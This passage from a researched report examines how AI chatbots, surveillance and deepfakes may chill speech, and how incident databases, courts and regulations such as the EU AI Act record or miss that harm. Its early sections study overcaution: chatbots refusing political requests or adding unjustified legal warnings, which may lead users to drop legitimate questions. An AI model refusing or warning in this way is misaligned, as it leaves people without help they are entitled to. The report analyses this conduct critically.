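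This is a reason to expect that refusals put people off, but an irritated user may rephrase the question, try another chatbot or complain rather than stop asking. The refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues also concerned missing or conflicting information. People are unlikely to be frightened when a chatbot says it doesn't know the answer, but they might be when it says their question breaks the rules.

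### Data that could connect the two

AI companies already hold much of the evidence that would show whether refusals lead to avoidance, or could collect it:

- **Abandoned drafts:** people type a question and delete it without sending it.
- **Rephrasing:** after a refusal, people ask again in vaguer or more cautious words.
- **Return rates:** people who have met a refusal or a warning come back less often than similar users who have not.
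- **Topics avoided:** people go on using the chatbot but no longer ask about the subject that it refused.

Each of these can have causes other than fear. People also delete drafts because they have found the answer themselves, and rephrase because the first attempt was unclear. Researchers therefore need the comparison with similar users, and the randomness of the models makes it easier. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a flyer against Japan's prime minister in three attempts out of five, so two users who send the same request can get different results by chance. If those who were refused ask fewer political questions over the next month than those who weren't, the refusal is probably the reason. Researchers could also compare users' behavior before and after the sudden changes that AI Watchman detects, because users had no warning of them.

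Records from one company don't show whether a user who stopped asking about something has taken the question elsewhere or dropped it. A user who expects another refusal may turn to a search engine and lose only a few seconds, while one who thinks the authorities are reading may not ask anywhere. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask users or, with their consent, follow them across several services. Collecting unsent drafts would also give users a new reason to be careful if they learnt that a company kept what they had decided not to send.

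### Testing with people

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of AI models can't detect harms that build up over many conversations, because they assume all users are alike, usually examine one response at a time, and measure a model's output rather than its effects on people. A tester may therefore identify manipulative language without knowing whether it manipulated anyone. The paper's examples are emotional dependence, manipulation and overreliance, but the argument applies at least as well to chilling effects. A user may stop asking questions after ten polite refusals, even though each one looks harmless when tested alone.

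They propose using realistic tasks, measuring how people change, and choosing deliberately between live participants, records of real conversations and simulated users. Their suggested measures include how many questions people ask, how often they revise them and how long they wait between questions.

Researchers could have several hundred people use a chatbot to research a local political dispute over several sessions. One group would get ordinary answers, another would get occasional refusals with a legal warning, and a third would see a notice that staff may review conversations. In the last session, everyone would use the same chatbot with no refusals or notices, so any difference in what the groups asked would come from their earlier experience. The researchers should also report results separately for people with more to lose, such as recent immigrants, since an average could hide a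 strong effect on them.

Simulated users would be cheaper, but they are a poor choice for this purpose. A program that imitates a nervous immigrant does not risk losing a visa, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that such simulations reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes. They suggest that testers could instead save money by using experiments with people to establish which kinds of response change behaviour, then looking for those responses without any users. For example, if legal warnings made people drop a subject, a count of unjustified legal warnings would be a better measure than the refusal rate.

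### Does the effect belong to the model?

A developer could object that fear of being watched comes from society, not from the model. A clinic that deletes every conversation and a ministry that keeps them all might use the same model. Users could behave quite differently in the two places even if the model's answers were identical, so no single score for the model would be right.

This is a good argument against blaming a model for all its users' fears. It is less convincing for refusals and warnings, which vary between models even under the same conditions. If two models ran in the same app under the same privacy rules, and users of one later asked fewer questions about abortion than users of the other, the model would have caused the difference. Its developer could reduce the effect by changing how the model responds.

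To measure the fear of being read, researchers need to test the whole product, including how long the company keeps conversations, who can see them and what gets an account banned. The Oversight Board deliberately excluded much of this so it could compare the underlying models. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that even controlled studies with people can measure effects on individuals but miss changes in institutions and social life. An experiment with volunteers will also miss people who have never opened a chatbot because they heard that chats are not private. Researchers could look for these people in surveys, or compare usage figures from before and after the news broke.

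## Records of AI incidents

Tests show how an AI model responds when researchers question it, while incident databases collect cases of alleged harm from AI systems in ordinary use. Most of these cases come from the news, and each normally has to be an event, so the databases are much better at recording a deepfake than the self-censorship that may follow it.

### How the two main databases work

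Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which lists Derrick Ingram's case. Human editors then decide whether the report describes an incident. By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

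Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the event?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To answer the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a voice. A danger that has not yet led to an event goes into a separate category, "issues", because the editors' definition of an incident is "eventy", as they put it in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). They added the category because reports that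 described no event had piled up in their queue.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly wealthy countries, runs a larger, mostly automatic monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. The models also classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

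The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers violations of human rights and harm to communities, including harm that AI causes indirectly. A chilling effect could qualify on either ground. By mid-2026 the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some are duplicates, because the monitor is likely to count an event again when an article about it appears more than four days later.

### A sexual deepfake, from report to record

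Suppose somebody posts a fabricated sexual video of a town councillor, the local newspaper reports it, and a reader submits the article to the AI Incident Database. The video passes the five-question test because somebody distributed it and it damaged a real person's reputation. If a researcher had made it as a demonstration and never released it, it would usually count as an issue rather than an incident.

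The editor dates the incident to the day the video first appeared and writes a description of about 500 characters. The editor lists "deepfake creators" as the people who used the system and "deepfake technology" as the system itself, without guessing which company's software they used. Under harmed parties, the editor enters a class of people, such as public officials, and may add the councillor's name because of her public role. The guide favours leaving out a private victim's name.

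Two other women on the council then decide not to stand again, and a student who had thought of entering politics drops the idea. None of them appears in the record. If one of the councillors told the newspaper why she was leaving, an editor could attach that article to the original incident, since later reports can add victims. But people who leave public life often give another reason, and the student has nothing to announce. Editors are also not allowed to list "women in local politics" as harmed based on a guess.

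Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. It must be detectable, and somebody must attribute it to AI. A record of it must exist and reach someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit the database's definition. If half of the cases reaching each of these six filters passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. If only one chilled person in ten noticed her own restraint, and one in ten of those blamed AI, the figure would be one in 1,600, assuming the other four filters still passed half.

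Even the deepfakes themselves are mostly missing from the incident database. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found dozens of incidents there involving intimate deepfakes, while UN Women's survey of only 641 women found about 38 deepfake victims. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that sexual deepfakes have become too common for incident reports to measure, and that researchers need surveys of how many people the deepfakes affect.

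### Harms with no clear date or victim

The editors describe cases that fit their format badly, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as one for each family. A chilling effect is even harder to date, since it starts when each person hears of the threat and may outlast the system that caused it.

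Paeth and colleagues also discuss harms that are spread across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them. They cite a report that YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It was unclear whether any single viewer had been harmed, but the editors recorded an incident because of the danger to society. The 2026 guide seems stricter, since editors using it are to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying individual events. An estimate that face scanning had kept 500 people away from a march would therefore be an issue, even if the evidence for it were strong.

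The editors face the same counterfactual problem as everyone else who studies chilling effects. Paeth and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to know whether a harm would have occurred without the AI system, and that it is hard to tell whether an intangible harm happened or merely could have. The editors therefore record allegations without ruling on them. The database lists "democratic integrity" as a harmed party in Ingram's case, which means that somebody has alleged the harm but doesn't show that anyone has measured it.

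Other researchers who use these records report the same gap. Hoffmann excludes harms that "do not materialize in discrete instances", such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly rarely produce anything to report. All of its cases came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, so none contains a child's own account.

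### Which risks become incidents

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the documentation that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They compared developers' concerns with 967 risks from research literature and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, counting all 37,401 mentions of risks in the documentation, including repeats.

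| Type of risk | Developers' documentation | Research literature | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |

The first three rows show the risks that are more prominent in the literature than in the incident record. Together they make up 37 per cent of the risks in the literature but fewer than 15 per cent of incidents. Most of those incidents concern privacy and security. Without that category, the shares are 25 per cent and 6 per cent.

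Researchers may be worrying about societal harms that seldom happen. Rao and colleagues think instead that these harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so fewer of them reach the news. The comparison can't settle this, because rare harms and unreported ones both leave few entries. It also doesn't show what share of AI harm consists of chilling effects, because none of the categories is specific to them. Surveillance, one of their main causes, falls under malicious use.

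### The missing denominator

Suppose people use a voice-cloning app a million times a year, one use in 10,000 harms somebody, and journalists report a tenth of those cases. The databases will then receive 10 reports:

reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported

The number of harms reported from an AI app will double if people use it twice as much, if each use becomes twice as dangerous, or if journalists become twice as likely to report each harm. To work out how dangerous the app is, researchers need to divide the number of harms by the number of uses. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of such denominators the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Regulators know how many miles self-driving cars travel, but nobody keeps a register of deepfakes, and it isn't clear whether to count the fakes, the people who see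 them or the people they depict.

Mengesha and colleagues show how raw incident counts can mislead. AI Incident Database entries involving Americans who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The number of these harmful responses grew, but the share of conversations containing them fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots.

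Press attention can distort counts of AI incidents in either direction. Excitement about AI leads to more reports, but journalists lose interest in a kind of incident once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, suggests that under-reporting is by far the larger problem.

Chilling effects make the denominator even harder to choose. A camera can deter people it never films, so the relevant denominator is the number of people who know about it, not the number of faces it scans. Fear can also lower the number of recorded incidents. Suppose 1,000 women in local politics post photographs of themselves, and 50 of them (5 per cent) become victims of sexual deepfakes. If fear drives 400 of them offline, the same rate produces only 30 victims. The drop would look like an improvement in the database, although the women who stayed online were no safer and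 400 others had left.

### Methods from epidemic surveillance

Public health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to classify AI incidents the way epidemiologists classify outbreaks. They defined six phases, from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare cases under effective control.

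They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The researchers assigned each of 85 months to a phase twice, first using the AI Incident Database and then using the state's collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 13 months, or 15.3 per cent. Some agreement would occur by luck, and here the expected figure was 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the two classifications achieved:

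κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news-based record gave almost no information about the phase in the official reports.

The test was hard to pass because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so those 46 could never match. Even if all the others had matched, kappa would have been only about 0.4. But the monthly counts, which don't depend on the phases, were also only weakly correlated, at 0.12. If news reports track car crashes this badly, they are unlikely to track changes in self-censorship.

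Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a good deal by reading the entries. Using only the database, they identified when the company Cruise started and stopped operating its cars in California, which matched two important shifts in the official data. However, they already knew the industry's history, which weakens this evidence.

They also analysed 296 deepfake incidents. No official count exists for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub as a substitute for exposure. Adjusted for this and for public attention, the number of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. The researchers interpret this as a change in reporting relative to the availability of tools, not as a measure of risk per person.

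### A study logged as one incident

In July 2026 the OECD's monitor logged the Oversight Board's study of chatbots and political criticism as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression*. The entry's AI-generated explanation classes the chatbots' refusals as a violation of human rights and calls the harm "realized and ongoing". The entry lists the general public and civil society as the affected parties but does not estimate how many people the refusals affected.

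The evidence does not fully support that explanation. The Board tested models, not users, so it did not show that any citizen gave up on a flyer. Editors at the AI Incident Database would probably have filed the study as an issue, because it reports a pattern and its failures occurred in testing. Whether the pattern counts as an "incident" thus depends on the database.

The entry shows that a database can record a diffuse harm, but the whole study counts as one incident, just as a single wrongful arrest would. The total would be the same whether the refusals had affected a hundred people or a hundred million, and it would not fall if every company fixed its models. If newspapers covered the study again a week later, the monitor might well log it again.

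### The case for incident records

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, defends such records by comparing AI with aviation. He argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that flying became safe because the industry studied its accidents, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The comparison works best for harms that resemble accidents. Incident records also have an advantage over surveys of fear, because each entry describes something concrete and cites sources that a doubtful reader can check. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded cases as a minimum, which helps answer claims that a harm is imaginary.

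The databases' reliance on the press is partly a strength for research on chilling effects. People react to threats they have heard about, and an incident database is roughly a list of threats that journalists have publicised. Researchers who found a cluster of deepfakes of women councillors in one region could ask whether other women there are leaving politics. They could also compare people's behaviour before and after a well-publicised incident.

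Researchers using these records to study chilling effects would need to choose the date carefully. The AI Incident Database dates an incident to the event itself where possible. By that rule, the New York police's Times Square search would be dated 2019, although the public learned of it only in 2025. The database also stores the publication date of the first report, which is a better guide to when a chilling effect could have begun. The average delay between an event and a report was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

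More complete reporting would improve the counts of some harms. McGregor explains that companies hesitate to document incidents because the people harmed could use the documents in court. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that eight of nine safety-critical industries did not rely on independent databases alone. They cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft enter the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. New legal duties to report serious AI incidents may make AI reporting more complete, but companies cannot report that someone decided not to join a protest.

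Publicity about incidents can itself cause alarm. Abraham and colleagues report that a post on the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale". Some experiments suggest that general warnings make people doubt genuine recordings. If so, a careless claim based on incident counts could add to the harm.

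A lack of recorded incidents is especially hard to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies and organisations. Atherton and McGregor add that coverage depends on press freedom, and warn that a lack of records does not mean a country has had no incidents. Where journalists are themselves afraid to report on surveillance, a severe chilling effect may leave no entries.

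## What courts, laws and company policies count as harm

People who hold back out of fear can sue, and opposing lawyers will then test their evidence more rigorously than a database editor would. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must first show standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. Some of the best-known American claims about surveillance failed at this step.

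### When fear is not an injury

After President Lyndon Johnson sent troops to Detroit during the riots of 1967, the US Army decided it needed to know more about civilian unrest. It began collecting reports on political activity and storing them in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland. Most of the information came from newspapers and other publications, but some came from agents who attended public meetings and noted who spoke and roughly how many people came. A group of civilians sued, arguing that the mere existence of this system inhibited them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected their claim five to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972).

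In *Laird*, Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that a government can violate the constitution by deterring speech without banning it. But he distinguished earlier cases, in which the government had regulated, forbidden or compelled something and the plaintiffs were subject to that power. In one, for example, teachers had lost their jobs under complicated loyalty rules. The Army had taken no action against the plaintiffs in *Laird*. *Constitutional Law* (Vento, 1973) summarises the ruling as requiring a specific objective harm, present or threatened, rather than only a "subjective" chill.

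The trial judge had asked the plaintiffs' lawyer what was chilling them. The lawyer first described a future riot in which soldiers would arrive with a list of troublemakers and lock them up. Later he said that "we're not quite sure exactly what they have in mind", and that this was what caused the chill. Penney's theory would predict such a reaction, since uncertainty is one of his four factors. But it was a weak legal argument, because a specific harm is harder to show when the threat is vague.

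The lawyer also conceded that his own clients were not "cowed and chilled" and said they were speaking for millions who were. The Court replied that, if so, his clients had no personal stake. This reasoning makes such suits hard to bring, because people the Army has silenced are unlikely to sue it, and a plaintiff's willingness to sue suggests that they haven't been silenced.

The rule is sensible in that anyone can claim to be afraid of an agency, but it excludes true claims along with invented ones. Burger also did not want judges to become permanent supervisors of army surveillance, as the Free Speech Center's *Laird v. Tatum* explains.

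Forty years later, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They had spent money to protect their contacts, for example by flying abroad to talk in person. They also lost by five votes to four, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The Court held that a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on a chain of five events. The government would have to target their foreign contacts, use this law to do so, get a special court's approval, intercept the messages, and pick up the plaintiffs' side of the conversation. It also held that people "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

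If each of the five steps were 80 per cent likely, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A lawyer would be careless to discuss a client's defence on a phone line with that chance of being tapped. In Schauer's account, even a tiny chance of a severe punishment can silence someone. In *Clapper*, the Court required the chance of harm to be close to 100 per cent, so most situations in which people sensibly hold back would fail the test. The Court noted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead, but thought the plaintiffs fell short of that too.

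Snowden's leaks began less than four months after the ruling, and the Wikimedia Foundation brought a new challenge in 2015 with better evidence. It argued on technical grounds that the National Security Agency must be copying some of its traffic, and it later added Penney's study of page views to show that readers had stayed away. The trial court ruled for the government in 2019. An appeals court upheld the result in 2021 because continuing the case would have exposed state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023. In eight years of litigation, no court decided whether surveillance had chilled anyone or caused the drop in readers.

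### A protester on the Moscow metro

European judges have been more willing to accept chilling effects as an argument. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the ride on a public Telegram channel and identified him. A week later they stopped him in the metro and, according to Glukhin, said facial recognition cameras had spotted him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (then about €280) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

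In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. He could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court accepted that the police had used it, partly because the government never clearly denied it. It also said that using such intrusive technology to find and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly.

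The judges found only that facial recognition could have a chilling effect. They saw no evidence that it had kept any Muscovite at home, and did not ask for any. Glukhin's own injury was an ordinary one, an arrest and a fine, and the possible effect on other people was a further reason to take it seriously. The ruling is useful to anyone fighting a similar arrest, but it is not evidence of how many people facial recognition deters.

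The same court has also relaxed the rule that defeated the plaintiffs in *Laird*. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it let a journalist challenge Russia's system of secret phone tapping without proof that anyone had tapped his phone. People whom such a law could affect may complain of its mere existence if their country gives them no effective remedy. This spares them from having to prove what the state keeps secret. The judges then examine whether the law has adequate safeguards, so the relaxed rule doesn't make the court any better at estimating the size of a chilling effect.

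### Donors to a pregnancy centre

In April 2026 the US Supreme Court showed that it, too, will accept chill as an injury under some conditions. New Jersey's attorney general had sent First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) that covered its donors' identities. All nine justices agreed that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) that issuing the subpoena was itself an injury because it would deter donors, even though no court had yet enforced it. The justices held that such a demand can chill donors even if only officials will see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026).

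First Choice did not have to count the donors it had lost. According to a passage quoted by Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group on the winning side, the Court relied on the organisation's allegations and declarations, earlier cases and "reasonable inferences". Deseret News (2026) reported that the Court also called the question narrow because it was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead.

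The difference from *Laird* is that New Jersey had used a compulsory power against one named organisation, whereas the Army had only collected information. The evidence of a chilling effect was no more rigorous. American judges will infer a chilling effect from common sense when the government demands something of the plaintiff, but may disregard a much better documented one when the government is only watching. Better measurement would therefore have changed few of these rulings. This is a problem for anyone worried about AI surveillance, which usually involves watching people without demanding anything from them.

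### Visa holders and their unions

The most important current test in the United States is a lawsuit over the monitoring of visa holders' social media. In October 2025, the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The unions represent many foreign graduate students and researchers. They claim that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for opinions it dislikes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech* (2025).

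UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges both surveillance and a public campaign in which senior officials threaten to punish foreigners for what they post, and then carry out some of the threats. The campaign matters legally because it shows the government actually using its power against people like the plaintiffs' members, which was missing in *Laird*.

The unions also asked their members about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents them, published the results. The percentages are the share of respondents aware of the programme who said they had changed their social media activity because of it:

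| Union | All respondents | Respondents who were not US citizens |
|---|---|---|
| UAW | over 60% | over 80% |
| CWA | over 30% | over 40% |

According to EFF, union members described deleting posts and whole accounts, avoiding rallies, and not wanting to be publicly identified with the union. They most often changed what they posted about the Trump administration and its policies. One member decided against reporting stolen wages, which would count as a chilling effect even to someone who places little value on social media posts.

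These figures are high, but they come from people who chose to answer a survey about a programme their union opposes. If members who had changed their behaviour were four times as likely to reply as those who hadn't, a true rate of 50 per cent would produce a survey result of 80 per cent. The survey could also understate the rate, since frightened visa holders may not want to answer questions about their politics. "Changed" covers everything from making an account private to abandoning it. The unions do not record their members' citizenship, so nobody can convert the percentages into a number of people.

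The comparison within each union is more persuasive than the totals. People without citizenship have more to lose and reported more change, as Schauer would expect. However, many of them may also be younger or more politically active than their colleagues. The UAW figure is also about twice the CWA figure, although both unions' members faced the same programme.

It is even less clear how much of this is due to AI. Someone who has seen the government detain a foreign student over an opinion may delete their own posts whether an official or a program reads them. But automation makes the threat more believable to a person with 200 followers, who could once assume that no official would ever read their posts.

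The U.S. Government (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions lacked standing and that three provisions of immigration law barred the order they wanted. The unions sent the judge the *First Choice* decision within days of its release. On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the lawsuit proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, he found that the unions had both associational standing, which allows a union to sue on behalf of its members, and organisational standing, which allows it to sue over damage to itself, such as members who stop taking part in union elections.

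Associational standing offers a way around the standing problem in *Laird*. A union can sue on behalf of a researcher who is afraid to put her name on a lawsuit against the department that controls her visa. Harm to the union itself may also be easier to document than her silence, since unions keep records of who joins and who votes.

Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls the decision the unions' first major win, but it is preliminary. Judges normally take a plaintiff's factual claims as true at this stage, so the government has yet to cross-examine anyone about the survey. As of mid-November, the court had neither ruled on whether the programme is lawful nor ordered any change to it.

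### Rules for assessing risk in advance

Lawsuits address harm after it has happened, but a growing number of rules call for companies and public bodies to consider it beforehand. This approach should suit chilling effects better because nobody has to find a victim first. In practice, these rules mention the relevant kinds of harm more often than they require anyone to measure them.

| Rule | Does it cover chill? | Must anyone measure it? |
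|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on live facial recognition by police | Yes, as a reason for the ban | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Only if a legal duty protecting rights was breached | No |
| EU AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | By implication | No, a description is enough |
| EU Digital Services Act | By implication, under expression and civic discourse | Large platforms must assess it, by methods they choose |
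| Council of Europe's HUDERIA | By implication, under rights and democracy | Users should rate severity and likelihood, but it is voluntary |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Not by name, though a company may add it | Only if the company identifies it as a systemic risk |
| US NIST framework | By implication, under democratic participation | No, it is voluntary |
| AI developers' safety frameworks | No | No |

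### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to recognising chilling effects as a harm. In Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory preamble, legislators warn that live facial recognition in public places may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly dissuade people from exercising their freedom of assembly, which is nearly a definition of a chilling effect. This warning helps to justify Article 5, which since February 2025 has banned police from using such systems except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack.

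The main attraction of a ban is that nobody has to measure the chilling effect. Legislators decided that the effect was likely and serious enough, so police forces don't have to estimate how many people would stay away from a march. But the ban covers only live identification. If officers photograph a crowd and run the faces through a database the next day, looser rules apply, although a protester may well find that just as frightening. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it would not cover a programme like those Snowden exposed.

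The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Only the last category could include a chilling effect. If a lawful camera system keeps 500 people away from a march, there is no serious incident because no obligation has been breached. If the system is unlawful, the breach is reportable whether or not it deterred anyone.

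The provider, usually the company that sold the system, must make the report, but it can't easily find out who stayed at home. The duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin.

A fundamental rights impact assessment, required by Article 27, looks more promising. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services have to describe:

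- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong.

Banks and insurers must do the same for some systems, such as those that score people's credit. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has since amended the Act to delay it until 2 December 2027.

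Under Article 27, a police force that wants to search old footage for faces would have to name the affected groups, which should include demonstrators, and state the risks to them. An official could comply by writing that "some people may feel less comfortable attending protests" and adding a sentence about staff training. Article 27 does not require a baseline, a survey or a later check on whether attendance fell, though a conscientious force could do all three voluntarily within the same form.

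### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these to include foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. This could cover a chilling effect, but only if the risk is specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Fear that a company keeps its chatbot's transcripts would not qualify, because it comes from a storage policy rather than from what the model can do. A model that made it practical to read a whole country's messages would fit the definition better.

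Developers can show that they follow these rules by signing a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must analyse: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights or to society as a whole.

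If a developer put chilling effects on its own list of systemic risks, it would have to model the risk, gather evidence and estimate how likely and severe it was. This would be the strictest duty in the table. A developer can avoid this duty by concluding at the start that the risk is not systemic, and it has a strong incentive to do so. The closest of the four named risks is harmful manipulation, which involves persuading people of something rather than making them stop voicing opinions they still hold.

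### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further in one respect because it already requires annual risk assessments. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from their algorithms. Article 34 lists negative effects on freedom of expression, on civic discourse and elections, and in relation to gender-based violence. The companies must then reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results.

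Stricter moderation may help women who leave a platform after a wave of sexual deepfakes but hurt users who stop joking about politicians because software keeps deleting their posts. A platform that took chilling effects seriously would therefore have to count both groups.

The law does not tell platforms to measure either. They must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but they may choose the method, and counting the posts they removed is much easier than counting the posts that nobody wrote. Article 40 may be the most useful provision for researchers, because it lets approved outsiders request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. They could use that data to check whether people post less after a threat or a deletion, without relying on the company's own account.

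### HUDERIA and NIST

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users first study the context in which a system will operate. They consult the people it may affect, assess the possible harms, and plan how to prevent or repair them. For each harm, they consider how serious it would be, how many people it would reach, whether it would be reversible, and how likely it is.

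HUDERIA suits chilling effects fairly well because it scores the number of people affected separately from the severity of the effect on each. A chilling effect may be slight for each person but reach a very large number of people. Consultation may also include people who would never file a complaint, though those most afraid of a police system are unlikely to come to a meeting about it. Governments that join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI must manage risks to rights and democracy, but HUDERIA is guidance and they may use another method.

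The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, also for voluntary use. Among the harms to consider, it lists damage to civil liberties and to democratic participation. Under the framework, organisations should also document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, which would help with chilling effects. A city that followed this instruction but did not measure protest attendance when reporting on its cameras would have to record the omission.

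### What AI developers watch for

Leading developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the catastrophic risks that would make them delay a model or add safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers risks such as biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar risks and added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

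The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the clearest reasons for leaving other harms out. It tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chilling effect builds up gradually and causes no deaths, so it would not meet these criteria even if researchers could measure it perfectly. The same version dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and left it to other company policies.

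This omission is defensible, because a framework for deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would probably get worse if it also had to cover every social harm. Usage policies cover some of what the framework leaves out. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models for certain kinds of surveillance, and enforcing these rules may prevent some chilling effects by stopping the surveillance that causes them. But the rules apply to customers, so they don't help people who hold back because they fear the company itself, and no developer has to find out how many such people there are.

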